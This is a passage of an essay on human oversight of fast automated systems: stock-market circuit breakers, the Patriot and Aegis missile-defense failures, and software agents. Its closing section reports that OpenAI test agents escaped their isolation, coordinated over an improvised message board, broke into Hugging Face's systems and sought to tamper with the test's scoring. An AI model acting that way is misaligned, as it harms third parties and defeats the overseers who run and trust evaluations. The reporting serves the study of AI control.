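A five-second pause is therefore mostly useful to other machines. It interrupts the cycle in which one program's sale causes the next, and gives programs time to place new offers. It also briefly makes speed less important. In normal E-mini trading, the earliest order at a given price executes first, so a millisecond's lead helps traders. The reopening auction instead collects orders for several seconds and then sets one starting price.

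An automatic halt may also help people afterwards, if prices stay calm long enough for them to step in. E-mini prices steadied after the pause in 2010, though the pause may not have been the reason.

A five-minute pause gives people time to read the news, call the exchange and check whether their own program has gone wrong. On an average day in 2025, about seven pauses began in the first 15 minutes of trading, so two or three securities were paused at any one time, few enough for people to look at each one.

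Limit Up-Limit Down filters out brief shortages of buyers or sellers before it pauses trading. The 15-second limit state gives programs and very attentive traders a chance to correct the shortage, and people get five minutes in the one case in nine where it remains. The number of pauses doesn't show how many traders used the time to think, because a trading firm could leave the whole pause to its programs.

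### Bad baselines and false alarms

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made Limit Up-Limit Down permanent, relied partly on an analysis by the agency's economists. Depending on the method, they found fewer extreme, temporary price swings than under the earlier single-stock breakers. The exchanges also reported canceling fewer trades.

But in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) found no reduction in canceled trades compared with the earlier breakers. Pauses became rarer for large companies' stocks and more common for other securities. All these studies compare two periods, so their results may partly reflect differences in how turbulent the market was. The evidence that the bands reduce price swings is reasonable but not overwhelming.

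The evidence is clearer that many early pauses were unnecessary. When trading opens, the system has no five-minute average yet, so it needs another reference price. Exchanges normally use the opening auction price, but some securities don't trade in that auction. Since Amendment 10 to the rules, exchanges have used the previous day's closing price for these securities. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the change. The drop was largest in the first half hour of trading and among smaller companies' stocks and other lower-tier securities.

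A poor baseline, not disorderly trading, therefore probably caused most of the earlier pauses. When a machine keeps halting for no good reason, its owner has reason to check the baseline before loosening the threshold, because a better baseline can remove false alarms without letting larger errors through.

The exchanges later tried to tighten the bands for exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Products with little trading have 10% bands, and the exchanges wanted 5% bands for almost all of them. In most cases where the tighter band would have blocked a trade, the price moved back within five or ten minutes, which suggested that the tighter band would have protected investors from bad prices.

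The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024. In its Federal Register order, it objected that the exchanges had pooled all the trades, so the results were dominated by a few heavily traded *leveraged* products, which multiply the daily gains and losses of whatever they follow. The data showed little about the nearly 2,000 other products the change would have affected. Some of them might have paused often for good reasons, such as news that changed their value. A threshold that works well on average can still be wrong for most of the systems it covers.

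### August 24, 2015

US stock markets opened in turmoil on August 24, 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Trading in these products halted more than three times each on average, while 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

One cause was that a safeguard in one part of the market had disrupted another. The New York Stock Exchange's protections against a crash delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Without current prices for those shares, traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth. But the delays cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time. According to Financial Advisor's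 *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*, the SEC's staff also blamed market orders to sell, which went through however far prices fell.

Restarting trading after a halt also caused problems. ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, points out that exchanges had no common rules for reopening a security, and thinks this may have added to the volatility. Markets Media's *SEC moves amend circuit breaker rules* describes a flaw that let trading resume a moment before the system had published new bands, so waiting orders could trade at extreme prices. A later amendment allows exchanges to apply temporary bands if the official ones are not ready.

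NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists further changes at NYSE Arca, its exchange for funds. Reopening auctions may settle within a wider range of prices, and a halt continues automatically if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. Both changes are meant to prevent repeated halts. If an auction has to settle close to the old price, many sellers may still be waiting when trading resumes. They push the price straight down to the next band, and trading halts again. A pause fixed at five minutes would end even if orders were still badly out of balance.

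So many halts also leave people little time to judge each one. If spread evenly over the trading day, 1,278 five-minute halts would keep an average of 16 securities paused at once, compared with fewer than one on an average day in 2025. ICI describes the first hour as the chaotic one, so the number was probably much higher then. A trader responsible for dozens of funds could hardly investigate them all in five minutes.

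### Halting the whole market

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), the financial industry adopted a market-wide circuit breaker the next year to give investors time to gather and assess information. The current version halts all trading in US stocks for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

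The three mechanisms differ in how much they stop and for how long:

| | Stop Logic (E-mini, 2010) | Limit Up-Limit Down | Market-wide breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What waiting orders would do to the price | Best bid or offer against a five-minute average | S&P 500 against the previous close |
| Threshold | 6 index points | 5% or more | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Length of pause | 5 seconds | 5 minutes, after 15 seconds at the limit | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |
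| What stops | One futures contract | One security on all exchanges | All US stocks |

The market-wide breaker tripped once in its first three decades, on October 27, 1997. It then tripped four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* gives the dates as March 9, 12, 16 and 18. All four halts were at the 7% level, and the other two levels have never tripped.

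### Selling before the halt

Traders know where the threshold is, and this can change their behavior before the market reaches it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to compare the same market with and without a breaker. During a halt, investors cannot sell, whatever news arrives. As the halt gets closer, owning shares becomes riskier, and some investors sell while they still can. Buyers face the same risk and will buy only at a lower price. The falling price brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell, a feedback loop economists call the *magnet effect*.

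Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the nearest threshold, trading volume increased, sharp falls became more likely, and price swings grew at an increasing rate. These results fit the model, but they are weaker evidence than its comparison of markets with and without a breaker, because nobody can observe March 2020 without one. The market approaches a 7% fall only on very bad days, when we would expect heavy selling and wild swings anyway.

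*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few stocks that rose to their daily price ceilings while the market as a whole was collapsing. By one measure, the pull toward the ceiling increased sixfold when the market index came within 3% of the threshold for a general halt. The sample was small, but the result suggests that one safeguard can strengthen the side effects of another.

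China's experience suggests that a tight threshold is risky. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that tripped at 5%. It tripped on two of its first four days, January 4 and 7, and the authorities withdrew it soon afterwards. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed price adjustments to new information and added to volatility and speculation. Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, so Chen thinks China needed a wider threshold than the US rather than a narrower one.

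There is less agreement about the American halts of March 2020. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold, and thinks it might have done fine without the halts. The Jamaica Observer's *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers effective* reports that the federation, the industry's trade body, reached a more favorable conclusion from detailed trading data. The trading firm Optiver also says in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the halts worked well and helped keep the market stable. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own safeguards, but the critics have not shown that the market would have done better without the halts. In Chen and colleagues' model, a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

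Several researchers suggest changing what the breaker measures. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading in addition to the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt triggered by the size of price swings has weaker side effects than one triggered by the price itself. *Circuit breakers and market runs* concludes that the right threshold depends on why people are selling. If many sellers are likely to need cash now, the breaker should be hard to trip, so that they can trade. If many are selling early because they fear trouble later, halting them does less harm and may help. A regulator watching the orders may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

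The magnet effect arises only if traders know about the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. A broken program like Knight Capital's, which repeats the same orders regardless of their results, will not speed up because a halt is near. Owners can therefore set tight limits on their own machines with less risk of this effect than an exchange setting limits for competing traders.

### Kill functions for trading firms

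An exchange's circuit breaker stops everyone who trades a security, including firms whose programs work properly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires each firm that uses trading algorithms to have its own "kill functionality". This must be able to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, including those from individual traders and trading desks, on every trading venue the firm is connected to.

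The regulation also requires the firm's monitoring systems to generate an alert within five seconds of an event such as an algorithm behaving unexpectedly or tripping a venue's circuit breaker. The firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. It must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

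Knight lost about $170,000 a second. At that rate, a five-second delay would cost $850,000, and if staff then took a minute to decide, the firm would lose another $10 million. The kill function would still stop the losses much sooner than Knight's 45 minutes, but most of the remaining loss would come from waiting for a person. A firm can reduce that loss by letting a program trigger the kill function when, say, the firm's total position exceeds a cap.

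Canceling orders also leaves completed trades in place. Knight would still have owned whatever shares it had bought by then, and somebody would have had to decide how to sell them. The European Commission therefore asks for checks before an order goes out, alerts while the firm trades, and checks of its financial risks afterward.

### Halts at night

Limit Up-Limit Down and the market-wide breaker were built for the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. US exchanges planned to start overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on December 6, 2026. Some brokers and private venues already offered it. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) cites an estimate that overnight trading made up 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

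*Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (Griffiths, 2025), written for the stock exchange MEMX, examined overnight trading in April and May 2025. Among stocks that traded at all, the median volume was 288 shares a night. With so little trading, a five-minute average is useless for most stocks.

In August 2026 the SEC therefore approved a simpler system for the night, described in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). It uses two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $25 and last trades at $26 before 7:45, its bands are

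lower band = $25 × 0.8 = $20.00

upper band = $26 × 1.2 = $31.20

This range is more than four times as wide as the daytime range for a $25 stock, and it stays fixed all night. Cheap stocks get an even wider range in percentage terms, because the bands must be at least $3 from the reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1.

The night system has no automatic pause. Exchanges reject orders outside the price bands, and trading inside them continues. The *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), which Nasdaq filed on behalf of all the exchanges, explains that a daytime pause lets traders reconsider and bring in more offers before the reopening auction. The exchanges expected too few traders at night for an auction to work well. The exchange that lists a stock may decide to halt it, but the halt then lasts the rest of the night.

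Overnight, a person has to decide whether to halt a stock, a decision that a program makes during the day. The person can consider why the price is moving. But somebody who can recognize the problem has to be on duty, and they may hesitate to halt the stock because they cannot reopen it before 4 a.m.

The exchanges estimated that the bands would affect about one security a night and less than 0.1% of overnight trading. They based this estimate on data from a private venue that already rejects orders more than 20% from a reference price. Because the rejected orders never became trades, the exchanges instead counted trades that came within about two percentage points of the limit. The estimate may be too low if exchange trading attracts different investors or if the market has an unusually bad night.

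Griffiths suggests that a better reference price would allow narrower bands. The night before trading opened on April 7, 2025, amid worries about tariffs, shares of the chipmaker Nvidia traded between 5.3% and 10% below their earlier reference price. A fixed band would have needed to be at least 10% wide to allow these trades, even though the highest and lowest prices were only about 5% apart. Griffiths recommends bands that follow the market for heavily traded stocks like Nvidia. The exchanges plan to introduce such bands in 2027, after studying how the first version works.

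The market-wide breaker still does not apply at night, so the whole market could fall by 15% overnight without tripping any automatic pause. Nobody calculates the S&P 500 index at night, so to extend the breaker, exchanges would have to measure something else, such as the price of a fund that follows the index. About two-thirds of the respondents in Griffiths' poll of market participants wanted a breaker that also works outside regular hours. Optiver wants stock and futures markets to coordinate their halts in the hours before the regular session, so that prices of closely related products don't drift apart.

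## Supervising missile defenses that fire within seconds

A stock exchange can halt trading when in doubt, because a mistaken halt mostly just delays trades. A missile defense crew has no such safe default, because firing by mistake may kill friendly pilots, and holding fire by mistake may let an incoming missile kill the people the crew is there to protect.

### From radar to launch

The US Army has used the Patriot air and missile defense system since 1984. A Patriot battery shoots down aircraft and missiles in five steps:

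1. The radar detects an object and follows it. Crews call the record of its movement a *track*.
2. The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. It uses the object's speed, location and electronic emissions, and its answer to an automatic radio query that identifies friendly aircraft.
3. The crew adds what it knows from other sources and applies the rules of engagement, which are orders about when it may fire.
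4. The crew or the computer decides whether to fire.
5. A missile launches and flies toward the target. The crew can still abort it in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes for the fourth step. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

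Crews can also choose between manual and automatic identification, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With manual identification, an operator evaluates each track and decides whether it is hostile. With automatic identification, the computer does this, so an operator may approve every shot and still rely entirely on the computer's judgment of what the target is.

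Operators can turn Patriot's automatic mode on or off, but they have few ways to influence the computer's decisions while it works. The Army adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and busier airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

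In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because semi-automatic mode was too slow. The Army left the war confident in Patriot, though scientists later disputed how many Scuds it had hit. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, but the other two targets were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. These figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to the people who use it.

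The computer classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew therefore had reason to think a missile was heading for their radar, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. They had less than 10 seconds to decide.

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and that an operator confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. They are presumably describing the Tornado shootdown, since the units that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode. If so, having a person in the loop did not prevent the first shootdown.

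Afterward, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, and the computer classed it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer coordinating the fire units from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the units were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the place where its target should have been, it switched to its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18.

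Under the standby arrangement, a routine order had become the decision to fire. A separate control for authorizing the shot, with an unmistakable name, would have given commanders their second look without this risk.

### Four kinds of fault

Operational tests before the war had given the Army evidence that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach crew training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could. Crews went to war believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

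Patriot crews' training gave them little reason to doubt the system. They practiced fixed routines, and the Army judged their readiness for combat by how well they performed them. The Army's inquiry criticized these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the chain of command.

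The order to ready the launchers was a failure of communication, because its effect on units in automatic mode differed from what the tactical director understood it to mean. The crews also had a poor picture of the air battle. Two people in a van made a battery's engagement decisions, an arrangement the Army later judged unworkable.

Army doctrine made all of this worse. The Army had made automatic mode the default and built a culture that emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

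Correct classification would have prevented both shootdowns. Better training might have prevented the second, because a tactical director who had the firing modes firmly in mind would have given a different order. It's less clear that training would have saved the Tornado, because even a skeptical crew might not have had time, in under 10 seconds, to check a track that seemed to be coming straight at it. A rule requiring a second source of evidence before firing could have saved the Tornado, but it would also have exposed the crew to any real anti-radiation missile.

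### Hawley's case against the warm body

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked in 2004 how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

The team traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, much as Bainbridge had described in chemical plants. Nobody had worked out exactly what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. The operators then showed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley puts little blame on them because they did what the Army had trained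 them to do.

Hawley's best-known conclusion from this experience is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." The crew can fire or hold fire, but it has no independent basis for choosing. Suppose a crew approves 95% of shots at real missiles and also 95% of shots at false tracks. Its approval then gives no information about whether a target is real, and the crew does less good than a machine that fires every time, because it lets 5% of the real missiles through.

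Training can help a crew do more than merely sit at the controls, but it cannot guarantee that the crew will catch the computer's mistakes. People are bad at staying alert for long periods and keeping track of the whole situation, as the experiments on vigilance and on taking over from automated cars also suggest. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise nearly autonomous systems, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects.

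Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a senior specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Because Hawley had expected such accidents, he may have been quick to find the causes he expected. However, the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about training and human control.

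### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the quickest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units. It stopped them from firing on their own authority, even in self-defense. They needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain it. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the decision did no harm, but it could have. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

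The Army also revised the chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions, and it accepted that the system is not always right. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 to training and began teaching crews how to question the computer's classification of a track.

In 2006 the Army tested new software and a fire coordination center at battalion headquarters. The center would let more people see the air battle and could take over the decision to fire. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent."

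This result is worrying but hard to interpret. Hawley points out that poorly trained crews could make good software look bad, and he does not say how many errors there were. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the current training standard could prepare them for. Even so, the request to release the software mostly left these problems out.

Eleven years after the test, Hawley found that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The content of training had improved, but training had not become much longer. The Army still moved people out of hands-on roles before they became truly proficient.

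### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same as Patriot. It tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can launch missiles without further human input. But it divides the automation into smaller parts, which the Navy calls doctrines. A doctrine is a set of conditions that people define in advance and the computer then applies. Kahn and colleagues describe five:

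| Doctrine | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| IFF | Sends the friend-or-foe query to objects in a certain area |
| Identification | Labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Drop-Track | Removes false tracks, such as weather, from the display |
| Auto SM | Picks out threats and alerts the crew, which decides whether to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it |

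The crew can switch on the three identification doctrines separately or together. Auto-Special works like an action envelope, because people decide in advance which targets the ship may fire on without further approval. For example, a ship's officers might allow automatic fire only at objects that fly faster than 600 meters a second, come within 20 kilometers and head for the ship. An airliner cruises at roughly 250 meters a second, so it would fall outside these limits. A slow cruise missile would too, so the crew would have to judge that threat themselves.

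The Navy also uses more people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty. The Army seems to have seen merit in this arrangement, since the fire coordination center it tested in 2006 resembled the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser.

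Yet an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, was responsible for a far deadlier mistake than either of Patriot's. On July 3, 1988, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. People had the decisive role and good data, and they still made the wrong decision. The design may still have been at fault, because a system can contain the right information and make it hard for a frightened crew to find.

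Crews that doubted their computers more might have spared the F/A-18 or the Tornado, but the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to trust its computer more, so general advice to be skeptical of automation is of limited use. Crews need to know the conditions under which the computer tends to be wrong, and they need enough time to recognize them. The 1991 manual recommends sending friendly aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer the query, but if time is short and no correct answer arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

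### What a few accidents can show

Two mistakes in 11 engagements is a rate of 18%, which the Army found unacceptable. But 11 is a very small sample. If every engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. Even this range is only rough, because commanders changed their procedures after the first shootdown, which may have changed the chance of a mistake.

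The 18% also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If friendly aircraft pass through Patriot's coverage 20,000 times and the computer mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile, it will produce two false targets. If the enemy fires nine missiles, two of 11 targets are false, as in 2003. If it fires 90, the share drops to about 2%, and if it fires none, every target is false. The computer is equally accurate in all three cases. A crew should therefore be more suspicious of a missile warning when the enemy has few missiles or has stopped firing them.

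A good record after an accident can also be misleading. If the true rate of mistakes had stayed at two in 11, there would still have been about a one in six chance of no mistakes in the next nine engagements. There were no further launches in that campaign, so the absence of further shootdowns could not be used to judge whether the changes had worked.

The accidents also do not show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues do not report how many engagements or near misses each system had, and a ship and a land battery face different threats. The death tolls differ largely because an airliner carries more people than a fighter.

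A single accident can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen, such as the belief that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile, and investigators can learn how the failure came about. Hawley thinks specialists are very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but very weak at predicting when or how often. Tests with many unfamiliar situations would give a better estimate of the error rate than waiting for accidents, provided the test crews have the same training as crews in the field.

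### When waiting for a person would fail

Hawley would keep automatic mode because he thinks some attacks clearly require it, above all a *saturation attack*, in which an enemy fires more missiles than the defenders can handle one by one.

In the earlier missile timing example, the crew had 10 seconds to decide and needed 8, so it could handle a single missile. If 12 arrive together and each needs its own decision, the crew needs 96 seconds and will decide on only one in time. Even missiles that arrive 7 seconds apart will overwhelm the crew, because it falls another second behind with each one and makes its fourth decision too late.

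Automatic mode lets the defense fire in time, but it doesn't give the supervisor time to check every shot. If checking a track still takes 8 seconds, the crew can review only one of the 12 shots before launch, so it is on the loop for that shot and out of the loop for the other 11. People could still make one decision about the whole attack, such as whether to allow automatic fire at all, and this is probably the most useful decision left to them.

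A crew that distrusts the system can also do harm by interfering too much. Hawley describes operators who give the automation too little freedom, the opposite of the error crews made in 2003. The Air Force's restrictions created the same danger, since a system that has to wait for permission may fire too late to stop a ballistic missile.

The argument is much weaker for aircraft. A mistake can kill friendly crews or airline passengers, and Hawley's work in the 1970s and 1980s suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against conventional air threats. An army can limit automatic fire to ballistic missiles, but the F/A-18 case shows that this protects aircraft only if the computer can tell them from ballistic missiles.

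One objection is that automatic defenses have lowered the standard of human control. For about 20 years before Hawley wrote, US missile defenses had to operate under "positive human control," a requirement that nobody had clearly defined. Hawley found that it had little effect on how the military designed or used the systems. Officials said they met it even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the control station. An organization that accepts this standard for missiles that arrive in seconds can easily accept it for weapons that leave people more time, because the rule is worded the same for both.

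Some defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people are applying the wrong standard. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" wrongly suggests continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. The article would instead emphasize the judgment of the people who authorize force before a weapon is deployed.

This is a fair description of where people can control a very fast weapon, but it moves the burden to those who decide beforehand how the weapon will be used. Before the 2003 invasion, the people who made these decisions for Patriot set automatic mode as the default, although tests had shown classification errors, and they did not tell the crews about those errors. Decisions made beforehand can replace judgment at the moment of firing only if the people making them know how the weapon fails and set limits accordingly.

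### The Pentagon's rules

US policy comes from a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator," but the change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

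The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The appropriate level may vary by weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Weapons must finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must end it or get further input from an operator.

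An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before the military fields it. Supervised defenses against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review if they protect bases or vehicles with people in them and are meant to target equipment, not people. They still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing, training and human judgment.

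The Department of Defense has widened the exemption, which earlier covered local defense of crewed bases and vehicles. The 2023 version also covers weapons located elsewhere that protect a base, as well as the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An automatic shot that protects a drone is harder to justify than one that protects a barracks, because waiting for a person to decide puts fewer lives at risk.

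This text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote in July that people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means. Patriot is hard to classify because its crew can change it from semi-autonomous to autonomous with a switch.

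Shortening the testing of missile defenses would be a mistake. The Army's tests had revealed Patriot's classification errors before the war, and the failure was in not acting on them.

### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called in 2021 for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow others within limits:

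- **Target:** only certain objects, such as those that are military by their nature
- **Area, duration and scale:** restricted so that people can exercise judgment over a specific attack
- **Situation:** for example, only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- **Supervision:** people must be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time

A missile defense that fires automatically only at ballistic missiles, over one base and during one attack, could probably meet the limits on target, area and duration. The target limit would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had classified the false track as a permitted target. An area limit could have saved it if commanders had kept friendly aircraft out of the zone where Patriot could fire automatically, since that protection does not depend on the computer's classification. A duration limit would reduce the hours in which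 radar interference could lead to a launch. Timely intervention is the hardest requirement to meet, because the crew may have less than 10 seconds to act.

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On November 21, 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to develop a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook but did not get them. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners saw it as two more years of delay.

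The conference left open whether the rules will be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block the accord in 2028.

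## Stopping and reversing fast software agents

People who run software agents often have hours or days to act, while a missile crew may have seconds to decide about a single target. But the people running agents first have to work out what the agents are doing, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The attack lasted days, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

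### How agents differ from trading programs

A trading program can do little except place, change and cancel orders, but an agent built on a language model can write code, send email and open accounts, and combine these actions in ways its owner did not foresee. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an agent that ran an office vending machine for Anthropic. When Anthropic tried the agent at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending cap would have limited the loss, but few owners would have thought to prohibit the agent from ordering live fish.

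An exchange can halt trading when a price moves too far, but agents have no equivalent figure to watch. After the July attack, the victim had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems, and the few successful actions were hidden among thousands of failed ones. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* notes that even a kill switch requires someone to see that it is needed. Wiener made the same point about the off switch.

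Agents also affect systems that belong to other people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how far an owner's control reaches. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop all of them. On a platform shared with other companies, it can stop only its own agents and depends on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

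When people call agents too fast to stop, the difficulty is often how many there are. Suppose an agent acts every 10 seconds and a person needs a minute to halt it. The agent takes six more actions in that minute, while a thousand agents working at the same speed take 6,000. If the person has to stop the thousand one at a time, at five seconds each, stopping them all takes 83 minutes, and the agents perform about 250,000 more actions in that time. A control that halts the whole group after five seconds would limit the total to 500.

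Running many agents also weakens safeguards that work well on one. If 99% of agents refuse to do something harmful, a single agent will probably refuse, but 10 out of a thousand will do it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. But agents improvised a message board and reached the internet. They searched the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for material that would help them pass.

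METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that from July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. The most common goal in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

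OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards or response, so the record of what its staff noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI.

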